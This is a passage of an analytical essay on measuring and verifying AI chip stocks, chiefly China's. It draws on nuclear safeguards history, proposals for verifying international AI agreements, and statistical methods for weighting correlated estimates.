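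Nvidia's claim to have located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips is weak evidence. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. They could be mistaken, since an operator may not know who owns a tenant's servers. Nvidia could help by publishing the number of chips it found at each site, but it would still be auditing a customer whose purchases it has reason to defend.

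A complete list of serial numbers from the companies that built the servers would settle the matter. An independent inspector could pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips running. If 50,000 of the 136,000 were missing, the chance of finding all of the first ten would be:

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Even if only 5,000 chips were missing, a sample of 80 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of any size from Nvidia's shorter list would include none of the missing chips if they were not on that list.

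CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census will be convincing only if the firm starts from the manufacturers' records and lets outsiders check them. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company. This puts the department in a better position than the law firm to get the manufacturers' records.

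### What nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the same kind of arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

From the 1970s, it mostly applied this formula at sites that governments had declared. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same centre.

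Similar failures followed. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments revealed another at Fordow in 2009. Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme in 2003. Syria never declared the building that Israel bombed in 2007, and the IAEA later concluded that it was very likely a reactor. In these cases the decisive information came from war, exiles, foreign intelligence or a confession, and accounting at declared sites would probably never have produced it.

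Inspections at declared sites sometimes expose undeclared work. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA analysed samples and found signs that it had done so several times. The hidden work had left traces in material that North Korea had to show the inspectors. Inspections also force a state that wants to cheat to build separate facilities, which costs money and involves more people who might talk.

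The IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to adopt. Those that do must report on much more of the supply chain, from uranium mines to the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium.

AI chips leave no such particles, and heat is a much less specific trace, but chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Nuclear plants handle liquids and powders that nobody can measure exactly. In 2003, Japan reported that it could not account for about 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai plant, around 3% of all that the plant had separated in 25 years. Much of this was probably in waste or due to measurement error, but the IAEA considers eight kilograms enough for a bomb. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers,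 so in principle an inspector's count can be exact.

### Following chips from the factory

Proposals for international agreements on AI start from the same two tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the declared uses of large amounts of compute from making sure there are no undeclared ones. The second task requires inspectors to account for all the work done at known data centres and to rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

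*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that following the chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips, while a data centre can be hard to recognise and several small ones can work together on one training run. Under this plan, inspectors would first locate the chips, at the factory or through declarations and site visits, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that they stayed where they were. Future chips could also report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, though this would require better protection against tampering.

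Supplier records would serve the same purpose as the equipment reports in the Additional Protocol. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and the declared sites had received only 90,000, inspectors would know that 10,000 were missing, but not where they were. Most of these records for Nvidia's chips are in Taiwan and the United States. For Huawei's chips, Beijing would have to give inspectors access to SMIC's factories and to the companies that make the memory for them. Inspectors would also have to find the chips sold before tracking began, which in China include hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

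Even very good tracking leaves a lot of compute unaccounted for. Suppose inspectors could track 98.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the world had at the end of 2025:

20 million × 1.5% = 300,000 H100e

A stock of 300,000 H100e is nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger. If the chips were all at one site and worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did on V3, they could repeat the main training of V4-Pro in about 27 hours. They would be slower if spread over 60 sites of 5,000 H100e each, but Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about that size may be able to train a large model together.

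The tracking rate can also be much lower in the country that matters than it is worldwide. If all 300,000 were in China, inspectors would be tracking only about 83% of the compute there, by ChinaTalk's count. Inspectors also can't know that they have reached 98.5% unless they know the world total very precisely. Epoch AI's double counting of Oracle's chips inflated its world total by about 5%, more than three times the 1.5% that would be missing. Only manufacturers' production records are likely to be accurate enough.

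People who work at a hidden site could reveal it even if the chip records had gaps. Both proposals recommend programmes for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which need little new technology. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each person had only a 0.1% chance, the result would fall to 18%. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but fear of punishment could silence all of them at once. Baker and colleagues therefore list the number and loyalty of the people involved as the main uncertainty about whistleblowing.

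Baker and colleagues also propose security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that record power use. Together with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, these form six largely independent layers, so the system could still work if one failed. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, and they treat satellite images and public information as supplements because these are less robust. Most of the methods outsiders now use to estimate China's compute rely on these less robust sources.

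### The cost of a false figure

Without an agreement, an estimator can give more weight to evidence that would be hard to falsify. The table ranks evidence from hardest to easiest to falsify. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could change places.

| Evidence | What a large false figure would require | What it leaves open even if true |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers checked on site against makers' records | False records at the maker as well as at the site | Chips missing from the makers' records |
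| Power and cooling of a large site | Spending on real equipment, or giving up computing power | Which chips are inside |
| Audited sales of foreign chip and memory makers | Securities fraud that auditors in another country fail to notice | Where the products ended up |
| Trade records from two countries | False entries that agree on both sides | Goods under the wrong description |
| Prospectuses of Chinese chipmakers | Risk of legal penalties at home | Performance in practice |
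| Chip-hours declared for a training run | A few numbers that fit together | Other runs and other chips |
| Official totals and press statements | A different number in an announcement | Definitions, units and coverage |

Larger lies are harder to sustain. A company could easily misstate 1% of its chips in almost any row, but a false figure for half a million chips would involve many more people and much more equipment. The difficulty also depends on whether the figure is too high or too low. A government can easily claim data centres that don't exist, but satellite images may soon show that they aren't there. To understate its compute, it only has to leave out a site, and outsiders then have to find the site before they can challenge the figure. The power check on the servers said to be in Thailand was so useful because it tested a claim that a large quantity was in one place.

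Foreign records are stronger evidence than Chinese ones, even when both describe the same chips, because Beijing could pressure a Chinese company's auditors but not easily Samsung's or Nvidia's. As Huawei replaces imported dies and memory with Chinese-made parts, fewer foreign companies will have records of its production.

Evidence that is hard to falsify can still be uninformative. The total electricity use of China's data centres would be hard to fake, but it is consistent with almost any plausible number of AI chips. The official figure of 1,590 exaflops would have been easy to invent, yet analysts can compare it directly with an independent count once they know its numerical precision.

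## Combining the indicators

An analyst who has checked every source ends up with several estimates of the same quantity, none of them very accurate. Averaging them usually gives a better answer than picking one. The improvement depends on the size of each estimate's error and on whether the errors have a common cause.

### Weighting lights against official growth

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, worked out how to weight two measures of economic growth, official statistics and night lights. They used an elasticity of about 0.3 to turn each country's growth in light into a prediction of its economic growth, then averaged this with the official figure:

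growth estimate = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from light

w = error variance of the light prediction ÷ (error variance of the light prediction + error variance of official growth)

The measure with the smaller error variance (its average squared error) gets the larger weight. For 30 countries with very weak statistical offices, the variances were nearly equal, at 0.037 for official growth over 13 years and 0.035 for the light prediction, so official growth gets a weight of 0.48. For 83 developing countries with better statistics, the variance for official growth was only 0.006, and its weight was 0.85. In the weaker group, the variances imply that official growth was typically off by about 1.5 percentage points a year, and the weighted average by about 1.0.

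Myanmar had the largest correction. Its government reported growth of 10.0% a year from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, the estimate from lights was 3.3%, and the weighted average of the two was 6.5%.

The weights depend on an assumption that the data cannot test. Henderson and colleagues had four unknowns: how much true growth varies between countries, how strongly light responds to it, and the errors in official growth and in light. They could calculate only three statistics from the data: how much official growth varies, how much light varies, and how closely the two move together. So they assumed that 90% of the variation in official growth among the countries with better statistics was real. The table shows how other assumptions would change the result.

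| Share of variation assumed real | Weight on official growth in the weaker group | Growth estimate for Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.56 | 7.0% |
| 90% | 0.48 | 6.5% |
| 80% | 0.41 | 6.0% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 5.0% |

The method also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. This is reasonable when a statistical office is merely short of staff, because the light prediction goes wrong for other reasons. For example, a new steel mill gives off more light than a software company of the same value.

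A government that lies makes errors in one direction, so averaging its figures with another measure only reduces the error. If an autocracy reported growth of 5.4% and night lights correctly indicated 4%, the average would still be 4.7%. The exaggeration can also spread to the other measure. If the analyst had estimated the link between light and growth from countries that all exaggerated by the same proportion, the lights would also predict 5.4%, and the two measures would agree even though both were wrong.

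The same can happen with compute. An analyst who uses data from companies that overstate their chip counts to work out how many chips go with a given amount of cooling will overestimate the chips at every other site. Concealment can also affect several indicators at once. If a Chinese company buys chips through a shell company and spreads them across ordinary buildings, the chips are harder to find through journalism, customs records and satellite images, so all three estimates will be too low.

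China's official total can still be useful if the analyst allows for possible misreporting. Suppose ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China is typically off by 30% and the official figure of 1.6 million by 50%. The formula then gives the official figure a weight of 0.26, and the combined estimate is about 1.75 million. If Beijing had exaggerated its total by 35%, that would raise the combined estimate by only about 8%.

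### Two estimates with the same mistake

Suppose two estimates are each good to a factor of 2.5, meaning that the 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by 2.5 to the estimate multiplied by 2.5. The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. Averaging the two estimates reduces this by an amount that depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical:

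combined error = 0.92 × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)

Correlation of 0: 0.92 × 0.71 ≈ 0.65, or a factor of 1.9

Correlation of 0.8: 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87, or a factor of 2.4

With a correlation of 0.8, the second estimate adds almost no information. Collecting more estimates of the same kind hardly helps, as the next table shows.

| Number of estimates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
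|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. An unlimited number of equally good estimates is as informative as two independent estimates if their correlation is 0.5, and as 1.25 if it is 0.8.

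A poor estimate with independent errors can be more valuable than a good one that repeats the errors of earlier estimates. If the first estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2.5, adding an independent estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would narrow the uncertainty to a factor of just over 2.3. Adding instead a second estimate accurate to within a factor of 2.5, but with errors that have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first, would narrow it slightly less. This is one reason the gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysian and Chinese trade records is useful. It covers only one smuggling route, but its errors come from customs forms, whereas most estimates of smuggling share the errors of the same newspaper investigations.

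Strong correlation can also give one estimate a negative weight. Suppose one estimate is 500,000 and good to a factor of two, while another is 700,000 and good to a factor of three, with a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are then 1.27 and −0.27, and the combined estimate is about 456,000, lower than either. This happens because both estimates probably err in the same direction and the weaker one errs further, so the gap between them suggests the direction of the error. Few analysts would trust this result, because nobody knows the correlation well enough. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that the combined result is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources.

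### How Epoch AI merged its smuggling estimates

Epoch AI combined its diversion and seller estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each simulation and averaging the two. It gave more weight to the diversion estimate, which had more court evidence behind it, but didn't state the weights. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging draws from the two simulations raises the median and narrows the interval, as Epoch AI notes. The median rises because both distributions have a long upper tail, so a draw of two million raises an average far more than a draw of 200,000 lowers it. The interval narrows because a high draw from one simulation is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The combined interval's upper end is about five and a half times its lower end, compared with nine or ten times for the separate estimates.

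The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. Epoch AI seems to have drawn the estimates independently, because if both distributions are lognormal, independent draws with a 60% weight on diversion give a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly the published result.

Averaging independent draws from two estimates makes the result look too precise if both estimates rest on the same evidence. Suppose an analyst runs the diversion model twice and averages independent draws from the two runs. The median rises from 530,000 to about 585,000, and the interval shrinks from 180,000–1.6 million to about 265,000–1.3 million, even though the second run added no information.

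Both simulations estimate the same total, so if one draw is 200,000 and the other is two million, at least one must be wrong, but averaging them records 1.1 million as an ordinary result. Averaging draws would be right for estimating the average of two different quantities, such as smuggling into two countries.

Two common alternatives are a mixture and a Bayesian update. In a mixture, the analyst picks one of the two estimates at random for each draw instead of averaging them. In a Bayesian update, the analyst treats both estimates as noisy readings of one true total and works out which totals would make both readings likely. The table shows both methods applied to lognormal versions of Epoch AI's estimates. The mixture gives each estimate equal weight, and the Bayesian rows start from the assumption that the total is equally likely to fall in any range that spans one doubling.

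| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion estimate alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Seller estimate alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's average of draws | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Mixture | 610,000 | 195,000–1.9 million |
| Bayesian, unrelated errors | 605,000 | 275,000–1.3 million |
| Bayesian, correlation of 0.4 | 600,000 | 235,000–1.5 million |
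| Bayesian, correlation of 0.8 | 590,000 | 200,000–1.7 million |

A mixture suits an analyst who thinks that one model is sound and the other badly wrong, but doesn't know which. The interval stays about as wide as before, even when the models agree. The Bayesian update can narrow the interval when they agree, but the analyst has to choose a correlation, and that choice largely determines the interval's width.

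The two estimates are probably partly correlated. They share several smuggling cases and rely on similar guesses about how many of the chips were B200s. But the diversion estimate depends mostly on the detection rate and the seller estimate mostly on sales per seller, and an error in one of these need not affect the other. A correlation of about 0.4 seems reasonable. That would put the median near 600,000 and the lower end of the interval at about 235,000, so Epoch AI's figures would be somewhat high but not misleading.

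### Two totals of 2.8 million

ChinaTalk's supply and demand estimates both came to about 2.8 million H100e. Two analysts made them separately and compared results only after finishing. The supply article says the match is a sign that "we may be on the right track", while the demand article says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

The match is weak evidence because nearly any share of China's chips in use that ChinaTalk thought plausible would have produced it. The demand estimate's last step divides by that share, and any value between 12% and 31% would have put the total inside the supply estimate's 90% interval. ChinaTalk calculated that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e. That is an average over the whole range, and near 20% the change is about 140,000.

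Several other inputs could also vary. The first three ranges below are from ChinaTalk, and the last two are illustrative. Each row changes only one input.

| Input to the demand estimate | Value used | Range | Resulting total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all chips in use | 20% | 10–30% | 5.6–1.9 million |
| Share of time that chips serving users are busy | 55% | 40–70% | 3.6–2.3 million |
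| Chips serving Chinese businesses | 50,000 | 20,000–70,000 | 2.5–3.0 million |
| Chips for surveillance, military and industrial AI | 45,000 | 22,500–90,000 | 2.6–3.2 million |
| Months a year that training clusters run | 4 | 2–8 | 3.4–2.5 million |

The supply estimate also has free parameters. The most important are the multiplier for unreported foreign clusters and the ranges in the smuggling simulation.

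The close match between the two totals is only weak evidence that the methods are unbiased. As a rough calculation, suppose the demand estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2.5. If neither method is biased, the chance that the totals fall within 5% of each other is about 6%. If the demand method has a bias that doubles its estimates, the chance is still about 3.5%. The match therefore favours no bias over a twofold bias by less than two to one.

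ChinaTalk's supply count shares more sources with Epoch AI's work than with ChinaTalk's own demand estimate. The supply count used Epoch AI's chip figures and a smuggling estimate built on the CNAS model. The demand estimate used neither, relying instead on DeepSeek's declared training hours, OpenAI's figures on business customers and a good deal of judgement.

The 20% utilisation figure may be a less obvious link. ChinaTalk took it from conversations and from "the common range proposed by others". Anyone who estimates what share of China's chips is in use needs some idea of how many chips there are. If those people had a total of two or three million in mind, dividing by their utilisation figure would return that same total.

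The two estimates also don't cover the same chips. The supply total includes chips rented abroad, while the demand article describes its result as China's own stock. If the demand result excludes rented chips, the comparable supply figure is 1.8 million, and the demand estimate is more than 50% higher. Correcting the double allowance for idle chips would lower the demand estimate to 1.4 million, half the supply total. The supply count is better treated as one estimate with a wide interval, and the demand calculation as a check that could have exposed only a very large error.

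Customs records provide a somewhat better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 analysis that used them to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up since 2022. The analysis puts China's share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China was about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. The dates differ, and both figures depend on estimates of Chinese production, but the analysis takes its import figures from a different kind of record.

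### Levels need a benchmark

Economists who study unofficial output, or the shadow economy, often combine indicators without choosing the weights themselves. They use a latent-variable model, which treats the hidden quantity as the common cause of several things they can observe, such as demand for cash and the number of people in registered work:

indicator = constant + sensitivity × hidden quantity + error

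Many versions also include likely causes of the hidden quantity, such as high taxes. The model estimates how reliable each indicator is from how closely the indicators move together. With three indicators, A, B and C, whose errors are unrelated:

share of A's variation that is real = correlation of A and B × correlation of A and C ÷ correlation of B and C

Suppose an analyst has data on yearly growth in chip imports (A), visible cooling capacity (B) and AI use (C) for many countries. If the correlations are 0.6 for A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C, the share for imports is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 75%. The same method gives 48% for cooling and 33% for AI use.

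A third measure of growth with unrelated errors would have given Henderson and colleagues the equation they were missing. They considered a related approach using drivers of growth, such as investment, but found none that predicted growth well enough in countries with poor statistics.

Shared errors badly distort these models' results. If the figures for imports and cooling came partly from the same company announcements, their correlation might rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The formula would then give imports a share of 100%, as if they contained no error, and the share for AI use would fall to 25%. The model would therefore give more weight to the two contaminated indicators and less to the independent one.

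Critics also object that the model cannot determine the level of the hidden quantity. If the shadow economy were twice as large in every year and each indicator half as sensitive to it, the data would look the same. The model therefore produces only an index, and economists have to take the level in some base year from another source. The published level may depend more on that source than on the model. For example, if the index rises by 30%, a base-year estimate of 10% of GDP leads to a final level of 13%, while an estimate of 20% leads to 26%.

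Nvidia's sales could be the benchmark that sets the scale of a worldwide model of compute. According to You, Somala and Edelman's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), Nvidia has given the most informative figures of any AI chip seller, with totals for its two main generations. These figures leave out China. American data centres whose contents are public could be used to estimate the relationship between cooling and chips, as Chinese counties were used to estimate the relationship between light and output for North Korea.

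Estimates for China need their own benchmark, and the H20 may be the best available. Nvidia's accounts imply that China legally bought about 1.5 million of them, so analysts could test what share of them a given method finds. Suppose a search of procurement notices turned up 15,000 H20s, or 1%. If the same search found 1,500 smuggled chips, and smuggled chips are no easier to find than legal ones, smugglers must have brought in at least 150,000. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule could serve as a benchmark for remote access if BIS published totals. For Huawei's chips, a random sample of serial numbers would be enough to estimate the total if the company numbers them in order.

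### What the precision is good for

Even a wide interval can be enough to show which of two very unequal states has more compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If China's total were 4.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's interval, these five companies would still own almost three times as much, although Chinese firms rent some of the five companies' chips.

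States with similar amounts of compute are harder to rank. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of two versions of a standard international data set on national income, published four years apart. Only five countries were among Africa's ten slowest-growing economies in both. A ranking of the countries with the tenth to twentieth largest stocks of AI chips would probably be just as unstable.

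Trends are easier to measure than levels because errors that recur every year partly cancel out. ChinaTalk's total is accurate to within a factor of about 1.6. If the same analyst repeated the count a year later with the same methods, and the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the estimated growth would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.25. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would be accurate only to within a factor of two. A second count with highly correlated errors is therefore useful for measuring growth, though it barely improves the estimate of the level.

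Growth in compute is also large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Errors that recur in one team's estimates can partly cancel when those estimates are compared with each other, but an analyst who switches between teams loses this benefit. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million for October 2026 is 64% above ChinaTalk's total, but differences in method could account for much of that gap. It is safer to compare the institute's figure with its own forecast of 8.8 million for 2027, which ServerNews reports.

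Some policy decisions don't need a more precise estimate than this. Delivering the two million H200s that Chinese buyers reportedly ordered would be a major increase in China's compute whether it had 4.8 million H100e (a 42% increase) or 1.8 million (111%).

Other decisions require about as much precision as the estimates can provide. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement of export controls would double the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve. Under a more transactional policy, the lead would peak at seven times that year and fall to five or three by 2030. If estimates of China's compute are accurate to within a factor of 1.6, a measured lead of six times could actually be between about four and ten. An analyst could therefore distinguish a lead of three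 from a lead of twelve, but not a lead of five from a lead of seven.

An analyst cannot detect a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e from an estimate of the total. The cluster would be less than 4% of 2.8 million, and the width of ChinaTalk's interval is 30 times the cluster's size. To narrow the interval enough, the analyst would need to average about 200 estimates as good as ChinaTalk's, all with unrelated errors. But such a cluster could repeat the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about three and a half days if it worked as efficiently as the chips that trained V3. The analyst would have to look for the site itself. If the chips were H100s in one place, they would need about 170 megawatts, and the cooling equipment would probably be visible from space. If the owner divided them among 50 ordinary buildings, each building would need only about 3.4 megawatts.
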